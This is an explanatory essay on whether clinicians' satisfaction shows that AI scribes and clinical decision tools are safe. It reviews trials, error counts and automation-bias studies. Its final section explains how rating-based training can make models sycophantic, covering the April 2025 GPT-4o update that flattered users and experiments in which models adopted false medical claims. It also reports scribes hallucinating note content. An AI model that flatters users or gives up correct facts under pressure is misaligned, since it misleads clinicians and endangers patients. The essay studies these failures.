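If everyone who noticed an error became dissatisfied with the scribe and everyone else was satisfied, the satisfaction rate would still be 94%, enough to pass a 90% threshold. The next table shows how this result changes with the error rate and the share of errors noticed.

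| Serious errors per 1,000 notes | Share noticed | Clinicians who noticed none | Serious errors in 100,000 notes | Errors nobody noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 30% | 99% | 20 | 14 |
| 1 | 30% | 94% | 100 | 70 |
| 1 | 10% | 98% | 100 | 90 |
| 5 | 30% | 74% | 500 | 350 |
| 5 | 10% | 90% | 500 | 450 |

A satisfaction questionnaire can't distinguish a scribe that makes few errors from one whose errors go unnoticed, so a scribe looks better when clinicians check less carefully. If they notice 10% of the errors instead of 30%, the share of clinicians who notice no errors rises from 94% to 98%, while the number of errors that get through rises from 70 to 90. A scribe that makes five errors per 1,000 notes could look almost as good as one that makes one, if its users checked less carefully.

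The problem is worse in a pilot because it has fewer users. Eighteen clinicians, the number who answered McLeod's questionnaire, would together sign 3,600 notes at this pace. At a rate of one serious error per 1,000 notes, those notes would contain three or four serious errors on average, but there would still be about a one in three chance that none of the 18 had noticed any.

The calculation assumes that errors fall evenly across clinicians, which is unlikely. A scribe might make more errors with one accent or in one specialty. If all 100 errors fell on 50 clinicians whose patients had an accent the scribe handled poorly, the other 450 (90%) would see none. The 50 would have good reason to complain, but an average over all 500 would hide most of their complaints.

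The figure of one in 1,000 is only an illustration, and measured error rates for scribes depend heavily on what reviewers count as an error. Satisfaction is a better guide when errors are frequent. If a scribe made a serious error in one note in 20 and clinicians noticed 30% of these errors, few clinicians would get through 200 notes without noticing one.

### Harm that arrives late or goes down as someone else's mistake

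Some errors stay invisible however carefully the clinician reads. Suppose an AI scribe leaves a penicillin allergy out of a note in March, and in November a doctor at another clinic relies on that note and prescribes penicillin, causing a reaction. The doctor who signed the note filled in her satisfaction questionnaire in April, so her answers could not reflect the reaction. She may never hear about it, and if she does, she may blame herself for signing the note.

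Missed alerts are even harder to trace. In *MDEF-AI*, Karraz and Shahin (2026) use the term "AI omission trust" for the tendency to find the absence of an alert reassuring, regardless of how often the tool misses cases. They give the example of a chest X-ray reader that finds 95% of lung nodules. When it marks a nodule, the radiologist can examine the spot and disagree. When it misses one of the other 5%, nothing prompts a second look, and the hospital records the miss as a radiologist's oversight in which the software seems to have played no part. Karraz and Shahin suggest that the danger grows as clinicians trust a tool more.

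This is a hypothesis from a conceptual paper, with no measurements of how often it happens. But Dr Rao's second patient, who had sepsis but no alert, illustrates the problem with the records. An incident report would record that a doctor diagnosed sepsis late. Dr Rao might not connect the delay with the software, so she would have no reason to lower her score of nine.

Even a clinician who knew about every error might reasonably stay satisfied. The scribe has saved her almost seven hours, so if she has found one bad error and corrected it, she has benefited overall. But a missed allergy mainly harms the patient, and only clinicians fill in the satisfaction questionnaire.

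### When the less popular design misled people less

Treating satisfaction as evidence of safety also assumes that clinicians who like a tool will check its output. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) gives a reason to doubt this. In its experiment, the designs that made people check more got somewhat worse ratings.

The 199 participants were adults in the United States, recruited as laypeople through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay. Each question showed a picture of a meal. Participants had to pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and then choose a replacement with a similar flavour and fewer carbohydrates. The researchers set a simulated AI to give correct advice 75% of the time. When it was wrong, it misidentified the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and so suggested replacing a different one.

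Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and a short explanation at once, in some cases with a note of how confident the AI was. Others used one of three designs that Buçinca and colleagues call cognitive forcing functions, which interrupt quick decisions to make people think about them. In the first, participants answered before seeing the advice and could then change their answer. In the second, they waited 30 seconds for the advice. In the third, they saw the advice only if they clicked for it. Another version had no AI. After each block of questions, participants rated the system from 1 to 5 on statements including one almost the same as a statement in the SUS: "I would like to use this system frequently."

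| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong pick | – | 64% | 48% |
| Would like to use it frequently (1–5) | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |
| Trusted its suggestions (1–5) | – | 3.91 | 3.72 |
| Found it complex (1–5) | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

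The forcing designs cut over-reliance in choosing the ingredient from 64% to 48%. Wrong advice still did harm, since people with no AI picked the right ingredient far more often on the same questions. For the full decision, which included the replacement, the fall in over-reliance was small and could have been due to chance.

The forcing designs did not make people more accurate overall either. The AI was wrong on only a quarter of the questions, and the averages imply that people did slightly worse with these designs when the AI was right (about 67% correct, compared with 72%). That gap may be due to chance too, but making people more sceptical can also make them reject good advice.

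People liked having an AI, and it did raise their accuracy on average. But how much they liked it was a poor guide to how well they did on questions the AI got wrong. Across the experiment, people who trusted the system more, or would rather use it, tended to do worse on those questions. Trust was correlated with following wrong advice about the ingredient, but not with following right advice.

Buçinca and colleagues conclude that a design's acceptability trades off against its performance, but their figures support a more cautious version of that claim. Across all participants, the forcing designs scored lower on trust and preference, but only the difference in complexity was statistically significant. The trade-off was clearer among the half of participants who said they enjoyed effortful thinking. Their over-reliance on the choice of ingredient fell from 77% to 57%, while their preference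 rating dropped from 3.75 to 3.44 and their trust rating from 3.89 to 3.56. The other half rated both kinds of design about equally.

A small difference in ratings can decide which designs meet a satisfaction target. A buyer who required an average of at least 3.7 for wanting to use the system frequently would accept the designs that showed advice at once (3.78) and reject the ones that made people think (3.62). Users of the accepted designs followed the system's wrong picks almost two-thirds of the time.

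Clinicians did not take part in the experiment, although Karraz and Shahin mistakenly describe it as if they had, so none of this shows that clinicians would behave in the same way. There are reasons to expect some of the results to apply to them. Experts also use mental shortcuts, and forcing functions came partly from medicine, where they include checklists and pauses to reconsider a diagnosis.

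But the participants got only 17% of full decisions right without help, so it made sense for them to defer to an AI that was right 75% of the time. A cardiologist reading an ECG has far more knowledge to check the advice against. She also has less time, and a 30-second wait for each of 20 patients would add ten minutes to her work. A clinical replication would have to measure both clinicians' errors and their ratings of the same designs, because measuring only one could not reveal a trade-off.

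Over-reliance is also open to objection as a measure. Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *Over-Relying on Reliance*, argue that researchers focus too much on trust, reliance, acceptance and performance on the AI's own task. Clinicians often take up only part of a recommendation, and a wrong suggestion may still lead them to order a test that helps the patient. A wrong pick in the food experiment was just an error, whereas following wrong advice on a ward can lead to anything from a useful blood test to a fatal dose. A hospital that replaced its satisfaction score with a count of how often clinicians agreed with the AI would therefore still know little about harm.

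### What dislike costs patients

Clinician satisfaction matters for patients in other ways. An accurate sepsis alert does not help patients if doctors have learned to close it unread. Karraz and Shahin cite a review of 41 primary care studies in which the most common barriers to decision support were too many alerts and disruption to clinicians' work. A satisfaction survey can detect both problems.

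Clinicians also find ways around software that they dislike but have to use. A nurse who finds a barcode scanner slow might keep a spare copy of a patient's wristband at the desk and scan that. The computer would then record a bedside check that never happened. The designer's safety calculations depend on that check taking place, so the scanner's unpopularity is a hazard.

It is reasonable to want clinicians to like a tool, because they will use it more, but greater use increases harm as well as benefit. Suppose that in every 10,000 uses one tool prevents four serious harms and causes one, while another prevents one and causes four. If use of each tool grows from 20,000 to 80,000 a year, the first goes from preventing a net 6 serious harms a year to preventing 24, and the second goes from causing a net 6 to causing 24. Because both tools gain the same popularity, a buyer who knows only how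 popular a tool is cannot tell which of the two the hospital has.

Clinicians may therefore need to accept a tool for it to do good, at least where they are free to ignore it, but their acceptance is not evidence that it does good. They may also accept a tool for reasons that have little to do with accuracy. Karraz and Shahin cite another study in which clinicians ranked a tool's fit with their workflow above its technical accuracy, which makes sense when they have many patients to see.

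### Burnout and reported errors

A stronger argument for popular tools is that if a scribe that clinicians like reduces their burnout, it might prevent errors unrelated to its notes. This is plausible, because an exhausted doctor may well misread a dose. In surveys, doctors with high burnout scores are also more likely than their colleagues to report having recently made a medical error.

Burnout and errors could also be associated for other reasons. Harming a patient may leave a doctor exhausted and detached, so the error may come before the burnout. Understaffing can cause both, and if it is causing the errors, a scribe would change little. Doctors also usually report their own errors in these surveys, and a demoralised doctor may count as an error something that a happier colleague would dismiss.

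The argument also requires that the tool lowers workload, that lower workload reduces burnout, and that less burnout leads to fewer errors. If each of these three links had a correlation of 0.3 and nothing else connected the tool to errors, the correlation between having the tool and making fewer errors would be 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 0.03. The effect on patients could therefore be too small to detect even if every link were real.

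Even if burnout does cause errors, the gain may be modest. Suppose half of a group of 500 doctors are burned out. If 12% of the burned-out doctors and 6% of the others report an error over three months, that is 45 doctors. If a popular scribe cut the burned-out share to 40%, and the doctors who recovered then reported errors at the lower rate, the number would fall to 42. That reduction is worthwhile, but doctors can report only the errors they know about, so neither figure would include the 70 unnoticed errors in the scribe example.

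To find out whether a scribe prevents errors by relieving its users, a hospital could give it to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians and have reviewers count both groups' errors, including those in the notes.

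## What do AI scribes show about satisfaction and accuracy?

Randomised trials of AI scribes have mainly measured how long clinicians spent on notes and how they felt about their work. Other studies have counted the errors in scribes' notes, but most did not measure users' satisfaction. Clinicians generally feel better with a scribe, but its drafts often leave something out and occasionally contain a dangerous mistake.

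### How a scribe turns speech into a note

In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes*, Palm, Manikantan and colleagues (2025) describe how Suki, a scribe made by the company that employed them, produces a note. The software collects details of the patient and the visit from the electronic record, then transcribes the recording and labels who is speaking. A language model turns the transcript into a structured note for the clinician's specialty. The clinician corrects and signs this draft before it is added to the patient's record.

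AI scribes can make errors at every step. The microphone picks up only what people say, so if a doctor finds a tender abdomen but doesn't mention it aloud, the scribe can't include it in the note. Maxim Topaz, who studies nursing and data science at Columbia University, told Federal Practitioner that scribes miss nonverbal cues for the same reason. During transcription, the software can get a drug's name wrong or attribute a sentence to the wrong person.

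The language model then condenses the conversation, and it may drop a symptom, change the meaning of a remark or add something nobody said. Researchers call such additions hallucinations. In an interview with Shryock (2025), *Are AI scribes safe?*, Topaz gave the examples of a note that lists a medicine as a new prescription when the patient mentioned having stopped it, and a note that describes a physical examination that never took place.

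Omissions are probably the hardest of these errors to notice on review, because the clinician can find them only by recalling the conversation. Biro (2025), in *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, points out that they may be even harder to notice when clinicians review their notes after seeing several patients. Suppose a doctor sees ten patients before reading the drafts at lunchtime. She will be surprised to read that her third patient takes methadone if he doesn't, but if he mentioned chest pain and the draft left it out, nothing on the screen will remind her. Topaz adds that a language model tends to fill gaps with plausible wording, so the note still seems complete.

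### Time saved and burnout

For *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) randomly divided 238 outpatient physicians from 14 specialties into three equal groups. One group got Microsoft's DAX Copilot, another got a scribe called Nabla, and the third worked as usual without a scribe. The trial ran for two months from November 2024. The table shows how each scribe group changed compared with the third group, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

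| | DAX Copilot | Nabla |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent writing notes | −1.7% (−9.4 to +5.9) | −9.5% (−17.2 to −1.8) |
| Task load (0–400) | −39.9 (−71.9 to −7.9) | −31.7 (−63.8 to +0.4) |
| Work exhaustion (0–4) | −0.32 (−0.55 to −0.08) | −0.23 (−0.46 to +0.01) |
| Mini-Z score for burnout, stress and working conditions (10–50, higher is better) | +2.83 (+1.28 to +4.37) | +2.69 (+1.14 to +4.23) |

Only Nabla saved a detectable amount of writing time, but DAX Copilot's users reported at least as much relief. Physicians used the scribes in about a third of their visits, so regular users may have gained more than these averages suggest. But everyone knew who had a scribe, so some of the improvement physicians reported in the questionnaires could reflect their expectations. The researchers want larger trials to confirm the results on well-being.

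The other randomised trial took place at UW Health, the University of Wisconsin's health system. In *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*, Afshar and Baumann (2026) randomly assigned 66 clinicians to receive a scribe called Abridge in one of three waves, and used those still waiting as the comparison group. Once clinicians had the scribe, they spent about 20 minutes less on notes per eight-hour workday (95% confidence interval 15 to 26 minutes, after the researchers removed a few implausible readings). With such readings removed, the fall in after-hours work was not statistically significant.

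Burnout fell by 0.44 points on a five-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.62), according to the review *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*. The share of clinicians with high work exhaustion dropped from 56% to 35%. The trial included only clinicians willing to use AI scribes, so those who dislike them might benefit less.

Most studies without random assignment found that burnout fell after clinicians started using AI scribes. In *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, which covered 263 clinicians in six health systems, the share who were burned out fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days. *Ambient Documentation Technology in Clinician Experience of Documentation Burden and Burnout* found that the share fell from 50.6% to 29.4% after six weeks at the hospital group Mass General Brigham.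 Respondents there gave a median of 8 out of 10 when asked how likely they were to recommend the scribe. But about 37% of those surveyed at six weeks used its drafts in fewer than a quarter of their visits, or never.

*Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* is an exception, as it found no significant change in burnout. Users of the scribe reported saving hours a week, although computer logs showed that they spent 13.6 fewer minutes a day writing notes. Topaz cites a similar gap in a Swedish study, where clinicians estimated that they spent 4.7 minutes on notes, but their measured editing time was 93 seconds.

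Time savings alone probably do not explain why clinicians feel better with AI scribes. A study across several institutions compared more than 1,800 AI scribe users with 6,770 other clinicians and found only modest savings. The study's senior author, Rebecca Mishuris, says in Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time* that these savings are unlikely to account fully for the changes in burnout. Human scribes can save much more time. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* cites a programme in two emergency departments where human scribes cut documentation time by 36%.

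The *Cognitive Workload* review pooled the burnout results and calculated the range in which the effect in a new setting would probably fall, and that range includes zero. A hospital that buys a scribe can reasonably hope for less burnout among its clinicians, but it should measure whether burnout falls.

### How good the drafts are

The Veterans Health Administration (VHA), which runs hospitals and clinics for US veterans, compared notes written by AI scribes with notes written by clinicians. University of Washington's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) describes the method. Researchers recorded five primary care visits with actors as patients, then had 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians write notes from the recordings. Thirty raters scored the notes without knowing who or what had written them. They used a modified version of the Physician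 Documentation Quality Instrument (PDQI-9) that rates ten qualities, such as accuracy, thoroughness and organisation, for a maximum of 50 points.

The clinicians' notes scored higher than the AI scribes' in all five cases and, on average, on all ten qualities. The gap was widest for a patient with low back pain, where the clinicians averaged 43.8 and the scribes 20.3, according to Federal Practitioner. For a heart failure visit, the averages were 38.4 and 32.8, according to the medical reference service epocrates. The scribes did especially badly when there was background noise or a speaker wore a mask.

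The comparison favoured the clinicians in one respect, because they could concentrate on a recording with no patient to look after. The averages also combine 11 products, and the researchers' contracts barred them from drawing conclusions about any single vendor, so a good scribe could go unnoticed among poor ones. Quality scores also don't measure how many dangerous errors a note contains, since a note can lose points for rambling and still be safe to act on.

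Biro and colleagues counted errors directly at MedStar Health, a hospital group based around Washington, DC. They turned recordings of 11 real visits into scripts. Medical residents read the doctor's part and researchers read the patient's, and one of two commercial AI scribes drafted a note from each reading. The residents then searched the 44 drafts for errors. They found 127, an average of 2.9 per draft, and 31 of the drafts (70%) contained at least one.

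About 69% of the errors were omissions, such as a physical examination that did not say which ear the findings came from. The two products had similar error totals, but omissions made up 83% of one scribe's errors and 54% of the other's. Irrelevant or misplaced text accounted for a quarter of the second scribe's errors. A hospital that switched products would have to change what its clinicians look for. Biro did not rate how much harm each error could do.

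*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, 2026) reports such ratings from a pilot at the University of California, Davis. In summer 2024, 31 physicians used a scribe for 7,545 real visits and assessed 356 of its drafts, usually within hours of seeing the patient. They rated each error from 0 (negligible risk) to 5 (potential for serious and imminent harm), assuming nobody corrected it. The table counts a rating of 4 or 5 as serious.

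| Error in the draft | Drafts with the error | Drafts in which it was serious |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 64 (18.0%) | 7 (2.0%) |
| Hallucination | 41 (11.5%) | 9 (2.5%) |
| Real information included or attributed wrongly | 33 (9.3%) | 5 (1.4%) |
| Biased wording or content | 4 (1.1%) | 2 (0.6%) |
| Any of these | 114 (32%) | 19 (5.3%) |

Physicians gave a 1 to irrelevant details, such as a patient's ability to use a computer, and a 2 to a draft that listed a spouse's anxiety medicine as the patient's. They gave a 4 to a false statement that the patient had diabetes, and to an instruction for a patient with ankle pain to start aspirin, which the doctor had not planned. One of the errors they rated 5 was the omission of a CT scan that the doctor had discussed. Omissions were the most common error, but hallucinations were more likely to be serious (9 of 41 hallucinations, compared with 7 of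 64 omissions).

The Davis physicians found errors in 32% of drafts and the MedStar residents in 70%. Much of that gap may come from how they checked. The residents were looking for errors in conversations they had just read aloud from a script, whereas the Davis physicians relied on memory and may have overlooked some omissions. Definitions also matter, because an omission in the Davis study was anything missing that the physician would have included, which is partly a matter of taste. Federal Practitioner reports that another simulation, led by Taylor Anderson of Oregon Health & Science University in 2025, found an average of 3.0 errors per case with the potential for moderate to severe harm.

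Clinicians also leave things out of their own notes. Topaz told Shryock that they failed to document about half of the problems patients raised aloud. A fair test of a scribe would therefore compare its notes with those clinicians write on an ordinary day.

At Davis, about one draft in 19 had a serious error, compared with one in 1,000 in the previous section's invented example. That is common enough for regular users to notice, and the physicians in the UCLA trial did notice errors. When asked how often they saw clinically significant inaccuracies, they gave average ratings of 2.7 for DAX Copilot and 2.8 for Nabla on a five-point scale, which corresponds to "occasionally". UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* says most of the inaccuracies were omissions or wrong pronouns.

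The same physicians reported less exhaustion and a lighter task load, so clinicians can notice a tool's significant mistakes and still feel better using it. The trial recorded only one patient safety event, which was mild, in roughly 15,000 visits with a scribe, though harm from an omission can take longer than two months to appear.

### What clinicians change before they sign

The counts from the VHA, MedStar and Davis all concern drafts, and what reaches the record depends on what clinicians correct. Anderson told Federal Practitioner that nobody had studied the overall quality of the edited notes that go into the chart. Some researchers have looked at particular features of notes in the record, such as whether they support the diagnosis codes.

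The Davis pilot gives some indirect evidence. The vendor supplied editing data for 960 notes, and physicians had signed 143 of them (14.9%) without changing a word. If serious errors were as common in those drafts as in the 356 that physicians assessed, about eight of the 143 would have entered the record with one. The true number may be lower, because a physician who reads a draft and finds nothing wrong has no reason to edit it. The editing data don't show whether physicians read the unchanged drafts before signing them.

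Heavy editing doesn't prove that a physician checked the note carefully, either. Half of the notes had 9% or fewer of their words changed, but the average for individual physicians ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. A physician who rewrites most of a draft may be correcting errors or just changing the style to suit her, and she could still overlook a missing symptom.

*Psychiatric Documentation and Management in Primary Care With Artificial Intelligence Scribe Use* (2026) goes beyond drafts by comparing notes from annual check-ups with and without a scribe, and how psychiatric symptoms were treated. This comparison can show whether doctors record or treat depression differently when they use a scribe. To find out which notes are more accurate, researchers would also need to know what the patients said.

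### What users' comments reveal

Clinicians who correct a draft sometimes tell the hospital what was wrong with it. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) analysed comments that physicians at the University of California, San Francisco typed into a scribe's app. The 470 physicians used the scribe in 50,123 visits and left 467 comments, fewer than one per 100 visits.

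The researchers used software to group similar comments and then checked the groups by hand. They set aside 77 comments that had nothing to do with safety, such as some feature requests. Of the remaining 390, the largest group (72, or 18.5%) concerned medicines, including wrong doses, misspelled drug names and vague instructions for changing a dose gradually. Another 59 concerned discussions, such as those about the risks of surgery, that the scribe had left out or recorded incompletely. In 37, the scribe had confused who said what, who was in the room or what the patient's past diagnoses were.

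An average rating would not show any of this. Only 55 of the 470 physicians left comments, so the other 415 could keep the average high even if all 55 gave poor ratings. A manager can check a specific comment, such as one about a wrong dose, whatever the average is.

Comments cannot show how common a hazard is, though. Dividing 72 by 50,123 gives about 0.14%, but that is only how often physicians complained about medicines. The 415 who wrote nothing may have seen no errors, or may have corrected them without commenting. One person left 151 comments, almost a third of the total. One group of comments, about missing sleep symptoms and sleep-clinic phone numbers, seems to come mainly from a single sleep specialist, so it doesn't show that the scribe is worse at sleep medicine. Dai and colleagues treat the comments as signs that problems exist and make no claim about the size of the risk.

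They also analysed 428 survey responses from 279 physicians, most of whom used other scribes. Some physicians said the notes were accurate and needed little editing, while others described invented diagnoses, examination findings and medication advice. The scribes may have worked better for some physicians than for others, or some physicians may have read their notes more closely.

### Whether to judge the draft, the signed note or later records

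In *AI Scribes*, an editorial published in *JMIR Medical Informatics* in February 2026, Coiera and Fraile-Navarro (2026) argue for measuring more than time saved. They accept that scribes reduce clinicians' paperwork, but say that nobody yet knows whether the tools are safe. They want researchers to compare patients' outcomes when clinicians use scribes with outcomes under other ways of taking notes, and to compare the new errors with those that tired, overloaded clinicians already make.

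They are also concerned that scribes could take away a chance to think, because writing a note makes a clinician decide what matters and which diagnosis fits. But a scribe could also free her attention for the patient. They cite a project in which experts judged that about one in six AI-drafted assessments before anaesthesia would negatively affect clinical decisions. Medical Economics (2026) reports on a review that found anecdotes of clinicians who did not recognise their own notes, or did not remember the patient at the next visit. Anecdotes can't show how often this happens or whether scribes cause it, since clinicians also forgot patients before they had scribes.

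In a commentary published with the VHA study, Aaron Tierney and Kristine Lee of the Permanente Medical Group, a large Californian medical practice, similarly called for research on how scribes perform in real care. In real care, a clinician edits the draft, so the signed note is the natural thing to judge.

Sorin and Klang (2026) replied to the editorial in August, arguing in *AI Scribe Safety* that researchers should keep following the note after the clinician signs it. If a draft omits breathlessness and nobody notices, the next doctor may not know the patient mentioned it. A wrong dose can pass into the next medication list, and other AI tools may repeat the error when they summarise the record. Clinicians already spread mistakes by copying and pasting old notes, and scribes can add new errors to those notes. Sorin and Klang give no figures for how often scribe errors spread this way.

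These proposals measure different things. Suppose 1,000 drafts contain 50 serious errors. Clinicians correct 40 of them and sign notes containing the other 10, and later clinicians act on or copy three of those. A hospital could truthfully report an error rate of 5%, 1% or 0.3%, depending on whether it counted the errors in drafts, the errors in signed notes, or only the errors that later clinicians acted on or copied. The 5% describes the software alone, while the 1% describes the software and its users together. A hospital with both figures can work out that its clinicians caught 80% of the serious errors.

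Drafts cost the least to test, and buyers can use them to compare products on the same recordings. Judging signed notes requires a recording of the visit, which some hospitals may not keep. Tracing errors through later records comes closest to measuring harm, but it takes years, and by then it may be impossible to tell a scribe's error from a person's. For a hospital deciding whether to keep a scribe, checking a sample of signed notes against recordings seems the best use of limited money, because it would show how many errors its clinicians miss.

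### Satisfaction and accuracy in the same people

Palm and colleagues obtained two notes for each of 97 recorded visits, one from the AI scribe Suki and one from a physician who worked from the same recording. Two reviewers in the relevant specialty judged each pair on accuracy and preference without knowing where the notes came from. The reviewers found hallucinations in 31% of the AI notes and 20% of the physicians' notes, but preferred the AI notes more often (47% against 39%, with the rest undecided).

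The reviewers also rated the AI notes as more thorough and better organised, which may explain their preference. They were not using the scribe in their own clinics, and the published averages do not show whether they preferred the particular notes in which they found hallucinations. Still, a vendor's own study found that the AI notes were more popular but less accurate.

The UCLA trial covered both satisfaction and accuracy among actual users, but it relied on physicians' own impressions of accuracy. UW Health did more to examine both. Afshar and Baumann report that seven of the ten trial participants interviewed afterwards were very positive. Nearly all said they would be disappointed, or would consider leaving, if the health system took the scribe away.

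The researchers also evaluated notes from all 66 participants. Notes written with the scribe averaged 6.87 on a 0-to-10 scale of how well they supported the final billing diagnoses, compared with 5.94 for notes written without it. A language model graded a sample of 7,966 notes, which averaged 4.44 for accuracy and 4.57 for thoroughness.

These results are encouraging because a tool that users liked also did well on the checks. But a note can support a billing diagnosis and still leave out an allergy, and Afshar and Baumann give no quality grades for notes written without the scribe. None of these studies compared each clinician's satisfaction to an independent count of errors in the notes they signed, so researchers do not know whether the most satisfied clinicians sign the most accurate notes or check their notes least.

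In UW Health's earlier pilot with 20 clinicians, enthusiasm existed alongside a serious documentation problem. *A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations*, by Afshar, Resnik and colleagues, reports that one user compared the change to going from walking to riding a bullet train. During the pilot, the share of diagnosis codes that the notes supported fell from 79% to 35%.

Professional coders found the drop in accuracy by checking 797 visits. It came from a change in the note template, not from the scribe's language model. The old template had displayed the diagnoses a clinician entered, as a reminder to write down the evidence for them, and notes made with the scribe no longer did. A new template and further training brought accuracy back to its earlier level. The main themes from interviews with ten of the users were clinic conditions, readiness to use the scribe and which tasks it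 suited.

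## What happens when users' ratings shape how a model behaves?

Hospitals mostly use ratings to judge a finished tool. Developers can also use them to train a language model to produce the kinds of answers that people rate highly. If people give high ratings to answers that agree with them, this training can make the model sycophantic, meaning that it tends to agree with or please users at the expense of accuracy.

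### How a rating changes a model

A language model first learns to predict text from a huge collection of writing. Developers then train it on examples of good answers, and many go on to use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which begins with people rating the model's answers. The raters may pick the better of two answers to the same question, or give a single answer a thumbs up or thumbs down.

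The developer then trains a second program, called a reward model, to predict these ratings. The reward model gives every answer a score. When the ratings are comparisons, the usual formula for turning two scores into a prediction is:

P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the formula predicts that people will choose A about 73% of the time. The developer adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit the choices people made.

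Finally, the language model writes answers to many questions, the reward model scores them, and the training software makes high-scoring answers more likely. Accuracy matters here only as far as it affects the ratings, so developers usually add other signals. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, considers whether answers are correct, helpful and safe as well as whether users like them. The weight of each signal affects how the model behaves.

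Clinicians' ratings change a model's behaviour only if someone trains the model on them or uses them to choose which version to release. If a hospital only collects the ratings, the model will keep answering the same way, however often clinicians click thumbs down.

### A doctor who suspects acid reflux

A doctor might ask a chatbot about a 58-year-old man with burning chest pain that comes on when he climbs stairs, spreads to his jaw and fades when he rests. She suspects acid reflux and asks which drug to start, but this pattern suggests angina, in which the heart muscle gets too little blood. The model can agree with her and name a reflux drug, or it can disagree and recommend an urgent check of his heart.

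She rates the answer before any test has shown whether her diagnosis was right. If she is sure of it, she will find an answer that agrees with her quick and useful, and an objection distracting.

Suppose 100 doctors each suggest a diagnosis, and 80 of them are correct. One model always agrees, while another objects to the 20 wrong diagnoses. Assume the doctors give a thumbs up to 90% of answers that agree with them and 50% of objections. If they waited for the test results before rating the answers, they might instead approve of 90% of those that proved right and 10% of those that proved wrong.

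| | Always agrees | Objects when the doctor is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 80 | 100 |
| Thumbs up if doctors rate at once | 90 | 82 |
| Thumbs up if doctors rate after the results | 74 | 90 |

Training on the immediate ratings would favour the less accurate model. Even if doctors approved of objections as often as agreement, both models would get 90 and the ratings would favour neither. They would favour the accurate model only if doctors liked a correct objection more than agreement, which usually requires doctors to realise that they were wrong.

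A good objection can help doctors realise they are wrong. If the answer points out that the pain comes on with exertion, the doctor can check that against what her patient told her. She would find it much harder to judge a claim about a rare drug interaction. *Helpful, harmless, honest?*, a critique of RLHF, argues that sycophancy can result from taking helpfulness to the extreme, because a model that treats its user as right will seem more helpful.

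### The update that OpenAI withdrew

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, and completed the release the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the updated model was too agreeable. It flattered users, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and started restoring the previous version on Monday.

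The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It writes that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses" and probably amplified the shift. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI did not publish a test that separated the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

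Ratings also helped the update pass its review. OpenAI had given it to a small number of users and looked at their thumbs up and thumbs down, their preferences and how much they used it. These users seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead because users had responded well. The trial was unlikely to expose the problem because it measured much the same thing that the new training signal rewarded.

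OpenAI has since said it will test models for sycophancy before release and let concerns about their behaviour block a release, even when user trials look good. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That may help, but only when users eventually discover that they got bad advice.

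Any claim that hospital satisfaction scores have made a deployed clinical model sycophantic would be an inference, and the GPT-4o episode does not show it. That would require a vendor to train its model on clinicians' ratings, or to keep releasing whichever version they rated higher, without a strong enough check on accuracy. This is plausible, and a hospital could ask its vendor whether it does either.

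### How often models abandon medical facts

Several experiments have measured sycophancy on medical questions, though most did not investigate whether training on ratings had caused it. *When helpfulness backfires* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested models on requests with a plain logical flaw, such as asking why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol, which is a brand of acetaminophen. GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini went along with all 50 requests. The models had matched brand and generic names almost perfectly in an earlier test, so ignorance does not explain this. When the prompt allowed them to refuse and reminded them to recall the facts first, GPT-4 and GPT-4o rejected 47 of the 50 and gave the right reason.

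Christophe, Abdul and colleagues (2026) report the experiment closest to the reflux case in *Overalignment in Frontier LLMs*. They gave models multiple-choice medical exam questions with an added sentence in which the user suggested a wrong answer. In another version, the user also claimed to be a medical expert. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 2.4 percentage points after the plain suggestion and by 4.4 points after the supposed expert's. DeepSeek V3.1's fell by 4.2 and 19.8 points. The leading models lost much less accuracy when the researchers moved the mention of an expert into the models' standing instructions, so the effect of a doctor's claim can depend greatly on its wording and placement.

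Doctors may also challenge an answer after reading it. *Why LLMs Give In* (Ping, Çarık and colleagues, 2026) tested five models that hospitals could run on their own computers, using 1.2 million trials. The models adopted a false claim in 2.5% of trials when it came with the original question, and in 7.0% when the user raised it only after the model had answered correctly. In these later challenges, the rate was 9.0% if the user claimed to be a physician and 5.1% if the user claimed to be a layperson.

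Putting the verified answer in the model's standing instructions only reduced the rate for later challenges from 7.8% to 6.3%. Invented evidence made models more likely to accept a false claim in the original question but less likely to accept one in a later challenge, perhaps because they examined the evidence more closely after they had answered.

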